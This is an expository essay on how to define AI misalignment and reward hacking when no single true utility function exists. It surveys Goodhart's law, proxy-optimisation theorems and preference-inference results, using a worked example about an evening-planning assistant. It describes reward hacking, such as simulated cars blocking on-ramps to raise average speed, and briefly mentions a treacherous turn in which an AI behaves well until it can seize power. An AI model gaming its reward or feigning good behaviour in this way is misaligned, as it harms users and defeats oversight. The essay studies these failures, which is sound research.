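# Defining misalignment without a single true utility function

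## The usual definition of misalignment and what it assumes

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, misalignment means a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Technical work usually makes this precise by comparing a true utility function, which measures how good each possible outcome is, with the function the system optimises in practice, such as a score from human raters or the number of tests a program passes. Researchers call the system misaligned when increasing the second function leads to outcomes that score badly on the first.

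This definition assumes that the true utility function exists. Many researchers doubt that a person has one, let alone a society. If they are right, "misaligned" and "proxy failure" need either a different definition or a good reason to keep the old one as a convenient fiction.

### Utility, reward, policy and proxy

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters. Giving coffee 1 and tea 2 describes a preference for tea just as well as giving them 1 and 100. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the numbers matter too, because the value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability. A coin flip between an outcome worth 2 and an outcome worth 10 is worth 6, so someone with that utility function prefers the flip to a certain outcome worth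 5. The reference utility function, usually written V, is the one researchers treat as the true standard when they call a system misaligned.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the scoring happens at a finer grain. A reward function gives a number to each step, that is, to a state of the environment together with the action that the system takes in it. When the reward function is the true one, researchers often write it R* or r*. A policy is a rule for acting: for every state it fixes an action, or the odds of each action. The expected return J of a policy π is the total reward that the policy collects on average,

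J(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …],

where s and a are the states and actions along the way and E is the average over everything that chance decides. For a language model the sum often shrinks to one term, since a whole answer y to a prompt x can count as a single action with a single reward r(x, y).

Developers can't give V to a training process, so they use a proxy, a quantity they can compute that stands in for what people want. A common proxy is a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a human rater would prefer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes one of the simplest ways to optimise against a proxy, which is to draw n answers from the language model and keep the one the proxy scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Reinforcement learning also optimises against the proxy, but it does so by changing the language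 model itself.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The worry about proxies is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Marilyn Strathern gave the popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's sentence mentions a regularity but no goal. Later writers added the goal when they made the idea precise.

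The version of Goodhart's law that alignment researchers use most comes from Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which distinguishes four ways a proxy U can stop tracking the true goal V. Most of its examples are about basketball, where V is ability and U is height.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind and the hardest to avoid. Suppose that U equals V plus random noise X. Picking the option with the highest U selects partly for high V and partly for high X, so that option's V will predictably be lower than its U. If V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, an option with U = 10 has an expected V of 5. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but the best player is not the tallest. The option with the highest U is still the best bet if nothing else is wrong.

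Extremal Goodhart is more harmful, because very high values of U can occur in circumstances unlike those in which people saw the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a small mathematical model, which starts with a cloud of points in which U and V are correlated and removes everything outside a large circle around the centre. The model then samples k points and keeps the one with the highest U. Raising k improves both U and V at first, but when k is large enough, the chosen point is at the edge of the circle where U is at its maximum and V is back to zero. The result then depends on the shape of the boundary and hardly at all on the correlation.

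In causal Goodhart, the proxy U is correlated with the goal V but does not cause it, so raising U directly leaves V unchanged. For example, someone who wants to increase their height (V) might notice that tall people are good at basketball (U) and start practising. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, add the case of a teacher who raises students' marks by editing them. This failure does not occur if one only selects among existing cases, since skilled players are taller on average.

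The remaining mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, needs a second agent with a different goal, W. This agent knows that U is the target and arranges for high U to coincide with high W, as when aspiring players lie about their height. Garrabrant's examples include the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well for as long as it lacks the power to take over. In this case, V is doing what humans want forever, and U is doing what they want in the training cases.

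V has the same role in all of these. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the true goal maps each possible state of the world to a real number. A regulator, their name for whoever is steering, does not know enough to act on that mapping, so it acts on a metric, which also maps states to real numbers. For instance, it may permit only states in which the metric is at least some threshold c. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and metric caused by optimisation. This account assumes that the goal, though it may be hard to see, exists in complete and fixed form before anyone starts optimising.

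### The unobserved true reward

Current work keeps the same structure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a long survey of how language models exploit flaws in their training signals, begin with r*(x, y), the "true, unobserved objective" that captures what developers actually want. Against it they set a proxy reward r̃(x, y), which developers build from human annotations, from the labels of another AI model or from automatic checks. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ fails to preserve the order in which r* ranks outputs. If r* puts a short correct answer above a long padded one and r̃ has them the other way round, that is misspecification. Wang and colleagues also define a "proxy gap",

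Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

and say that reward hacking occurs when optimisation systematically shifts probability towards outputs that maximise r̃ while degrading r*. (A separate formal notion, hackability, treats the matter as a relation between two reward functions.)

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, training maximises the average score from the reward model minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model. The true reward, r*, does not appear in that formula. People use it only afterwards, when they want to say that the result is bad. Doubts about r* therefore affect only the diagnosis of misalignment, not the training procedure.

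The two formulas also require different assumptions about r*. Misspecification requires only that r* rank outputs from better to worse. The proxy gap requires true and proxy scores to be on a common scale, since adding 10 to every proxy score changes Δ everywhere without changing which output a maximiser picks. Even if people can rank outputs, it does not follow that subtracting one score from the other is meaningful.

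Wang and colleagues describe human objectives as "inherently high-dimensional, context-dependent, and multi-criteria", and their central hypothesis is that reward hacking arises because training compresses these objectives into a single score. But they write the true objective as r* = f(z; x, y), where z is the list of relevant features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and f also returns a single number. The true reward therefore compresses z too. They stipulate that it is correct, unlike the proxy, but the formalism doesn't specify what would make one way of trading truthfulness against tone correct.

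Narrower studies rest on the same assumption. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) treat the reward function as a proxy for "the true objective" and study the prediction that performance on that objective falls once optimisation of the proxy passes a critical point. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi discuss how to tell when optimising a metric helps an intended goal and when it does harm, and they put the word "unknown" in brackets before that goal. The assumption is reasonable in a simulated maze, where the builder can stipulate V and the mathematics applies. It becomes a problem when researchers extend the conclusion to a person, for whom nobody has stipulated V.

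The blogger nostalgebraist described the difficulty in general terms in a passage that *Recursive Goodhart's Law* quotes. Explaining why falling prey to Goodhart's law is bad requires a standard for calling some results worse than others, and any standard anyone writes down turns out, on close inspection, to have Goodhart problems of its own. A formal example can show that a cautious strategy earns more money than a reckless one, but anyone who accepts the example has already accepted that there is one true target.

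### Steiner's question

In 2021 the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner tried to do without the true target in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts. He had set out to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but came to think that this framing was leading him to talk nonsense. He argued that people are physical systems with no V stored inside them. To infer preferences from a brain and its behaviour, somebody must decide which physical system counts as the person, what state the environment is in, how to draw inferences from that system in that environment, what to do when the person is inconsistent, and how to extend the result to new situations. He sees no single privileged way of making these choices, and different choices can give very different preferences.

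A reader replied that the list shows only that the right description of a person's values is hard to find, not that none exists. Steiner answered that his target was mainly the naive picture, in which humans have a utility function and one can tell how well an AI system is doing by comparing its results with that function. He said the big question was how to talk formally about misalignment without assuming a unique standard for judging the results. The reader agreed that the question was interesting, but still thought that Steiner was calling the picture false while arguing only that it was too hard to apply.

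Another reader suggested that people might have coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to be in, and that V could be assembled from these. Steiner objected that even the smallest pieces have the original problem. They must still be inferred from behaviour that is sometimes irrational even within one environment, and they cannot be broken down further. This seems right, but it defeats the proposal only if people are never close enough to rational at any level for a utility function to be a good approximation, and Steiner asserted this more than he showed it. His own answer, in the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, is to compare inferred values only with other inferred values.

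There are four reasons to doubt V. First, a person's values have to be inferred, and reasonable methods of inference can disagree about the same person. Second, some options may be incomparable. A person may be unable to rank a life in music against a life in medicine, yet not think the two equally good. Third, people differ from one another. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a committee whose members want incompatible things, so there may be no metric that correlates positively with all their goals. Fourth, preferences change. A commenter on *Recursive Goodhart's Law* observed that a function that once approximately described someone's preferences becomes a risk if people hold on to it after those preferences have changed.

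People can disagree with each other even if each of them has a utility function, and a person's preferences can change over time even if they have a utility function on any given day. Incomparability raises a more basic doubt, because it concerns whether numbers can properly describe even one person's preferences at one moment.

### Orderings and dominance

An ordering of outcomes is complete if, for any two outcomes x and y, x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as x, or both. When both hold, x and y are equally good. An ordering is incomplete if neither holds for some pair, which is then unranked. A person with such an ordering has incomplete preferences.

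Leaving two options unranked is different from ranking them as equal, and a small improvement to one of them shows the difference. If someone regards two jobs as exactly equal, an extra ten euros a month for one of them should decide the choice. For many people choosing between a post in an orchestra and a post in a hospital, adding ten euros to the orchestra's pay would not decide the choice, even though they plainly prefer the orchestra post with the ten euros to the same post without it, so they did not regard the two jobs as equal to begin with.

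A utility function cannot represent two options as unranked. It assigns each option a real number, and of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Describing a person by a single utility function therefore assumes that the person's preferences are complete.

Several functions together can represent an incomplete ordering of outcomes. A criterion is any standard for ranking outcomes, such as one person's utility function or a separate value like health. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good by every criterion and better by at least one. Ranking outcomes by dominance alone usually gives an incomplete ordering, because neither of two outcomes dominates if each is better than the other by some criterion. Dominance requires only the order within each criterion, so nobody has to decide how many points of health are worth one point of income.

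### A shared case

The definitions of misalignment that researchers have proposed are easier to compare on a single invented example. An AI assistant plans the evenings of a user called Ana. It can carry out one of four plans, A to D, or do nothing. Doing nothing is the baseline, in which her evening goes as it would have without the assistant.

Three models of Ana each describe what she values. The first is based on what she says she wants, the second on what she does when left to herself, and the third on what she endorses on reflection. The assistant has access to none of these models and optimises a proxy.

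| Option | What Ana says | What Ana does | What Ana endorses on reflection | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan A | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Plan C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Plan D | 4 | 4 | 25 | 7 |

Higher numbers are better, and each column compares the options under one reading. Comparing numbers across columns requires the further assumption that a point is worth the same in each. This assumption matters a lot for plan D, because its 25 is far larger than any other score in the table if the columns share a scale, but shows only that it ranks first in its column if they don't.

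An assistant that maximises the proxy picks plan C, at 9. If C is unavailable it picks plan B, at 8.

Under the usual definition, an assistant that picks plan C is misaligned on any of the three readings of V, because C leaves Ana worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. Plan B is harder to classify. If V is what Ana says, B is the best plan, and the proxy serves her perfectly once C is excluded. If V is what she does, B is worse than doing nothing, and the assistant should have picked A. If V is what she endorses on reflection, B is slightly better than nothing but far worse than D. The definition can't classify B until someone chooses a reading, and it provides no way to choose one.

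## Keeping a true utility function as a modelling assumption

Researchers can keep V as a modelling assumption without believing that anyone has a true utility function. Adam Shimi, who told Steiner that his list showed only how hard values are to find, gave a reason for doing so. He treats Goodhart's law as an impossibility result, and such a result is stronger if it holds even under assumptions that make the task easier. A proof that no burglar can open a certain safe within an hour, even with half the combination, also covers burglars who have none of it. Similarly, Shimi argued that if optimising a proxy goes wrong even when true values exist, the problem remains when they don't. He expected it to get worse, or at least to change.

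V is also useful in practice, because it lets researchers prove when a proxy will fail and measure how much the failure costs.

### When optimisation lowers utility without limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who can change the world only through a robot. A state s of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about, and the human's utility V rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy that depends on J < L of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

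The paper's example is a recommender system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility, V, is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the system optimizes a proxy that includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, V rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

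Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for ad revenue, so the proxy could not yet be at its maximum.

This need not be a disaster, since the floors might be at acceptable levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when it is one. The theorem concerns the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint and have V of at least some level u, ignoring the floors. This set is compact if moving the state far enough in any direction eventually either exhausts the resources or takes V below u. They prove that the set is compact for every u exactly when, for any u, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that continued optimisation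 brings V down to u or below. A low enough floor can therefore make the loss of utility arbitrarily large. The typical cause is diminishing returns, because, given some technical conditions, the set is compact if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as each attribute grows.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates this with a two-attribute example. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with V = x + y and the resource constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither attribute can fall below 0. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, so V = 6.64. Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, and the robot wastes nothing.

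| Stage | x | y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Robot has used the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Robot has traded away some beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty is at its floor of 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Final state if the floor were −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| Final state if the floor were −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.32, however much beauty the robot sacrifices. So once the robot has sacrificed enough beauty, each further point lost lowers V by almost a full point.

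Neth has two objections to the compactness condition. First, the condition doesn't guarantee harm when the floor is high. If the same robot starts at x = 2 and y = 2, where V is 4, it again ends with V at 4.25, which is an improvement. Second, the condition excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If we map x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of states, compactness fails, but the robot still drives the world into the same bad corner.

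Neth prefers a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. A start at (3, 3) meets this condition, but one at (2, 2) does not. Since optimisation drives omitted attributes to their floors, it eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start if Actual Balance holds. The condition needs only an ordering of states, which Neth notes can be incomplete.

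### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies leave attributes out, but people often choose a proxy because it has correlated with what they want in the past. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this correlation. They wanted to exclude absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Optimising that proxy lowers the true reward, but nobody would call it reward hacking. They also needed a threshold, because a mediocre result isn't necessarily caused by hacking.

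A reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, meets both needs. A reward function R̃ counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward R* across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. A policy π optimised for R̃ is then reward hacking if

J(π, R*) < J(π_ref, R*),

that is, if it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well among human drivers. When they optimised average speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The median true reward fell from −2,280 under the reference policy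 to −57,380.

With R* in the model, they could also prove a guarantee:

[J(π, R*) − J(π_ref, R*)] / σ* ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

Here σ* and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, and χ² measures how much the mix of states and actions under π differs from that under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. The guarantee is a reason to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, with a smaller penalty when the correlation is stronger. In the traffic simulator, the penalised policy reached −1,150, about twice as good as the reference policy and not far from the −930 of a policy trained on the true reward.

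Other researchers use a stipulated R* to compare methods. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct a hand-written proxy by learning from preferences between pairs of behaviours. They call the proxy misspecified if its best policy earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward. They describe the true reward as unobservable, but their benchmarks include one, and they generate the preferences with a statistical model of choice instead of asking people. They can therefore score every method exactly. Karwowski and colleagues likewise needed a true objective to measure the size of the Goodhart effect.

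Laidlaw and colleagues had no true reward for their language-model experiment, so they stipulated one, using a large reward model as R* and a smaller one as the proxy. Optimising the proxy without restraint lowered the large model's score from 16.37 to 9.16, while optimising it with their penalty raised the score to 16.94. They did not train directly on the large model because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too. But the large model was the true reward in this experiment, so they must have used some further standard to judge that it had been hacked. The measurements show how one reward model's score changes when training optimises another, and their relevance to human values depends on how well the large model represents those values.

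### Baseline value, orthogonal value and catastrophe

A policy can perform worse than a reference policy without being catastrophic. If a household robot knocks over a vase, for example, things are only slightly worse than they would have been without the robot. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore introduces a scale with two reference points.

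Baseline value, written V^∅, is the true return that people can expect if they do not deploy the agent. Orthogonal value, V^⊥, is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has no statistical connection to what people want. To make it definite, Marklund and colleagues draw the sequence from the simplest such distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. An agent's expected true return is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if it is at most

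η · V^⊥ + (1 − η) · V^∅.

At η = 0, the outcome is no better than it would be without the agent. At η = 1, the agent has wiped out everything that made the world suit people better than an arbitrary one. The scale makes sense only where baseline value is higher than orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves.

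In one of their examples, the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one randomly placed spot to seek and another to avoid. A sequence unrelated to these spots is as likely to be near one as the other, so orthogonal value is exactly 0. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the further progress they would make by themselves. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 would have lost half of the baseline value, which makes it 0.5-catastrophic.

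The computer game Minecraft illustrates such a loss more clearly. Suppose a player has spent years building a city. A very short program could destroy it by filling the game's world with random blocks or with only air. Marklund and colleagues compare this with the worst case for a designer terrified of spiders, a city where every building looks like a giant spider. They think worst-case value is the wrong benchmark, since the usual worry about AI is that it will destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing something else. They also argue that Laidlaw's reference policy may be so good that doing worse than it causes no real harm, and that a single threshold cannot separate a slight loss from ruin.

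The true reward function r* in this definition is random. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could write down their own preferences if they had enough time. The probability distribution over r* represents the designers' uncertainty, before they have spent that time, about which specification is right, not doubt that a right one exists. Steiner doubts the assumption that enough time would settle the question. If different ways of deliberating would lead the same designer to different specifications, more time would not reveal a single correct r*. The definition also averages returns over all candidates for r*, which requires them to share a scale.

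### What Shimi's argument still needs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is conditional. If V exists and meets certain conditions, optimising a proxy eventually lowers it. For a person who has no V, the condition is false and the theorem has no consequences. (An unknown V is less of a problem here, because the condition may still be true.)

In the safe example, success means opening the safe whether or not the burglar knows half the combination, so knowing half only makes the task easier. In Goodhart's law, V is a favourable assumption because it gives the designer something definite to aim at, but it also defines success. Without V, the claim that the proxy "lowered V" has no meaning, and failure has to be defined some other way. To connect the cases with and without V, Shimi needs a standard of success that applies to both, under which any method that works for people without V would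 also work for people with V.

Suppose several models each give a reading of what a person values, and no fact makes any one reading correct. Under a strict standard, a method succeeds only if no reading ranks its result below doing nothing. Shimi is right under this standard, because a method that fails by one reading fails outright, and adding readings can only make success harder. Under a lenient standard, a method fails only if every reading ranks its result below doing nothing, so adding readings makes success easier.

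In the happiness and beauty example, the robot starts from x = 3 and y = 3 and ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the only reading is x + y, this is a loss, from 6 to 4.25. If we add a reading on which only happiness matters, the person has gained by that reading, from 3 to 4.25. The robot still fails the strict standard but no longer fails the lenient one. So under the lenient standard, dropping the single V removes a failure that was provable with it, which Shimi thought could not happen.

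Actual Balance suggests a premise that would make the argument work under either standard: every reading ranks the starting state above every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors. If the robot's optimisation settles, it ends in such a state, so the result would be a loss on every reading, and nobody would have to say which reading is true. How plausible the premise is depends on what the proxy omits. Any sensible reading will rank the states this way if the proxy omits breathable air, but some may not if it omits beauty. Shimi's conclusion is therefore well supported for extreme optimisation that destroys things people need on any account of their values. It remains unproven for milder failures, where his hedged claim that the difficulty might only become different is safer.

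### Whether every value learner is doomed

Steiner calls this way of thinking Absolute Goodhart, meaning proxy failure judged against fixed true values. He grants that it helps people recognise bad behaviour in AI systems, but complains that it doesn't help them design good systems. If human values are an almost impossibly small target and every miss is harmful, then any AI system that infers what people want from evidence about them (a value learner) seems doomed before anyone builds it.

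Recent theorems give him some support. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that passes a test before deployment. In their simplest model, the agent's value function must match the human one on all but a fraction β of possible states. They call the agent's function catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. They prove that a catastrophic function can pass the test whenever β allows a mismatch on even one state, unless people regard some state as perfect or all states as equal.

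Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People assign a utility of 0.9 to the setting in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the settings in which one train turns, and 0 to the setting in which both turn and crash. An agent that agrees on the first three settings but assigns 1.0 to the crash is wrong about only one setting in four, but if it is a strong optimiser it will choose the crash. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and an error about one of them can still be enough to cause a crash.

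Defenders of V can reply that these results are about what could pass a test, and about unlimited optimisation. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function can satisfy their condition, but not that training is likely to produce one. They also recommend limiting optimisation, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of actions.

Other work that assumes V also offers remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when V does. They also show that a human who keeps revising the proxy can achieve steady improvement, as long as the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe.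 However, they prove that, within their model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount yields valuable results.

The reply shows that assuming V does not make every design hopeless, but it is less useful to a designer who wants to apply the remedies. Neth objects that revising the proxy as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose requires measuring every attribute and how much V depends on it, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. Laidlaw's guarantee has a similar problem because it contains r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, and a designer who doesn't know which reading is the true reward doesn't know r.

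### The shared case with one reading declared true

For Ana's assistant, declaring one reading true supplies these missing numbers. Laidlaw's definition also needs a reference policy whose behaviour varies, because a correlation requires variation. Suppose an earlier assistant left her evening alone, carried out plan A or carried out plan B, each a third of the time. To set the scale of catastrophe, suppose an evening planned at random would be worth 0 on every reading. The baseline value is 5.

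| Reading declared true | Correlation of proxy with V | V of plan C | Highest η for plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ana says | 0.98 | 2 | 0.6 |
| What Ana does | −0.79 | 3 | 0.4 |
| What Ana endorses on reflection | 0.76 | 1 | 0.8 |

Plan C is misaligned on every reading and loses between 40 and 80 per cent of the difference between an ordinary evening and a random one. Whether picking it is reward hacking depends on the reading. If V is what Ana says or what she endorses, picking plan C is reward hacking, because the proxy correlated with V under the earlier assistant and plan C scores lower on V than that assistant did. If V is what she does, the correlation was negative, so the proxy never counted as a proxy for V by Laidlaw's definition, and picking plan C is the result of a bad objective.

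If C is unavailable and the assistant picks plan B, it is not reward hacking on any reading of V. If V is what Ana says or what she endorses, B scores higher on V than the earlier assistant did. If V is what she does, the proxy again doesn't qualify as a proxy, but B is 0.4-catastrophic, as C is.

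## Comparing different models of what a person values

Instead of relying on a true utility function, Steiner proposes comparing different models of what a person values with one another. If enough evidence could eventually show which model was correct, the models would be rival guesses about V, and comparing them would be only a stopgap. His proposal therefore needs some reason to think that evidence alone cannot identify one correct model. The best reason available is a theorem about inferring goals from behaviour.

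### Any goals fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows a person's environment and entire policy π, and so would learn nothing from watching the person longer. The observer still has to split the policy into a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and represents all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

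Every reward function R belongs to some planner-reward pair that fits the person's policy π. To prove this, take the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Three fitting pairs show how little we can infer about a person's reward function from their behaviour. To define them, let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to the action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

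| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | Rational, and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | Anti-rational, and always does the worst thing |
| Ignores rewards and follows π | 0 everywhere | Has no goals |

Suppose Ana looks at her phone until midnight every night. Four different accounts of what she wants predict this behaviour. She may want exactly this, she may want the opposite and always choose wrongly, or she may want nothing at all. Her friends would probably prefer the fourth account, that she wants to sleep earlier but finds the phone hard to put down.

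Researchers already knew of other ways in which behaviour underdetermines a reward function, but these are less troubling. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any preference. Two goals that lead a rational person to act alike in one environment may lead to different actions in another, so an observer can tell them apart by looking at more environments. When the person's rationality is also unknown, the reward functions that fit the behaviour can imply different preferences, and observing more environments does not settle which is right.

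The ambiguity could be harmful to someone relying on an AI system. Regret is the difference between the best return available and the return a policy gets. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any policy the system follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, observing that behaviour can't rule this one out.

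### Why simpler explanations are no better

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any fitting pair gives π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a program that outputs π needs only a few more lines to output any of the three absurd pairs in the table, so those pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. For example, if π takes a million bits and the extra code takes a hundred in each case, every fitting pair needs at least 999,900 bits, and the three absurd pairs need at most 1,000,100.

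Even if the sensible account of Ana were equally simple, an account with the opposite goals would fit her behaviour just as well. For any planner p and reward function R, we can pair −R with a new planner that treats every reward function as its negative. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. The reversed pair takes hardly any extra code to write down, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

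These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as "0" and every other pair takes pages to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as finding a maximum or changing a sign, have short programs.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible account has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to settle what counts as a mistake. People in different cultures disagree about that, and individuals sometimes change their minds. This part of the argument is plausible but less secure. Steiner doesn't need it, because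 the tie between R and −R already shows that simplicity cannot pick out the right reading.

People still judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Stuart Armstrong suggests extracting them from the very similar ways people model each other. Nearly everyone infers that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. These shared assumptions work best on easy cases, and the evidence that people disagree about rationality suggests that they do not settle harder ones. If they settled every case, they could define a V.

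*Training human models is an unsolved problem* points out that a model in which people are perfectly rational implies that they don't care much about humanity's survival, since they aren't taking the best actions to secure it. A model that allows for laziness, bias and poor foresight avoids this conclusion, but each allowance makes it harder to tell which values people have.

A reader of *Is my result wrong*, where Armstrong returned to the theorem, objected that the theorem's mathematics never connects "values" to anything observable. The reader compared a person's values to the filenames on a hard disk. A complete physical simulation of the person or the disk would not need them, but values and filenames are useful for making approximate predictions.

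### Competent preferences

Steiner bases his account of values on prediction. He calls a preference competent if treating the person as an agent with that preference is very useful for predicting what they do. Someone competently prefers two bananas to one if assuming they have this preference reliably predicts their choices across many ordinary situations. If their answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which they hear arguments for and against bananas, the preference is incompetent, even if they state it sincerely.

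He suggests measuring competence roughly as

competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity.

A model gains one bit each time it doubles the probability of what the person does next, and loses one bit for every binary digit in its description. If a banana preference takes 20 bits to describe and gains 50 bits over a year, it scores 30. The model doesn't have to explain the rest of the person's life. Steiner compares such a model to the ideal gas law, which is useful for some systems under some conditions and isn't meant to be fundamental.

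When a reader asked what it would mean to violate a competent preference, Steiner considered the worry that the definition makes violations rare. If Ana always gets one banana, perhaps the most predictive theory is that she prefers two except when an assistant gives her one. He answered that competence doesn't depend on how often people get what they want. Someone who has only ever received one banana at a time can still competently prefer two, if that preference helps explain how they have reacted to the shortage.

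The formula alone is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because an anti-rational person who hates bananas is as predictable as a rational person who likes them, and almost as simple to describe. Steiner avoids the problem by admitting only "agent-shaped" models with something like human limitations. That restriction is a normative assumption, and he acknowledges that he has no definition of it.

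Competent preferences can also conflict. Someone may want bacon and want to stay slim, and both desires may predict their behaviour well. An assistant can't satisfy every competent preference, so Steiner looks for cases where the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. He calls these one-sided competent preferences. In one of his examples, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they removed from a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it up before handing it over. Assuming that the trainers wanted a clean pool predicts the trainers' behaviour far better than assuming that they wanted a pool full of scraps, so observers can call the result a failure without knowing the trainers' complete utility functions.

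### Meta-preferences and the domain of validity

One-sided preferences do not cover every failure, because an AI system might produce plans that people are too confused to evaluate, and then nobody has a competent preference against them. Many people would still distrust a plan from a system with an alien picture of what they value. Steiner attributes this distrust to meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should infer, reconcile and extend one's preferences. People use meta-preferences when they attribute some of their own behaviour to addiction or bias rather than to what they really want.

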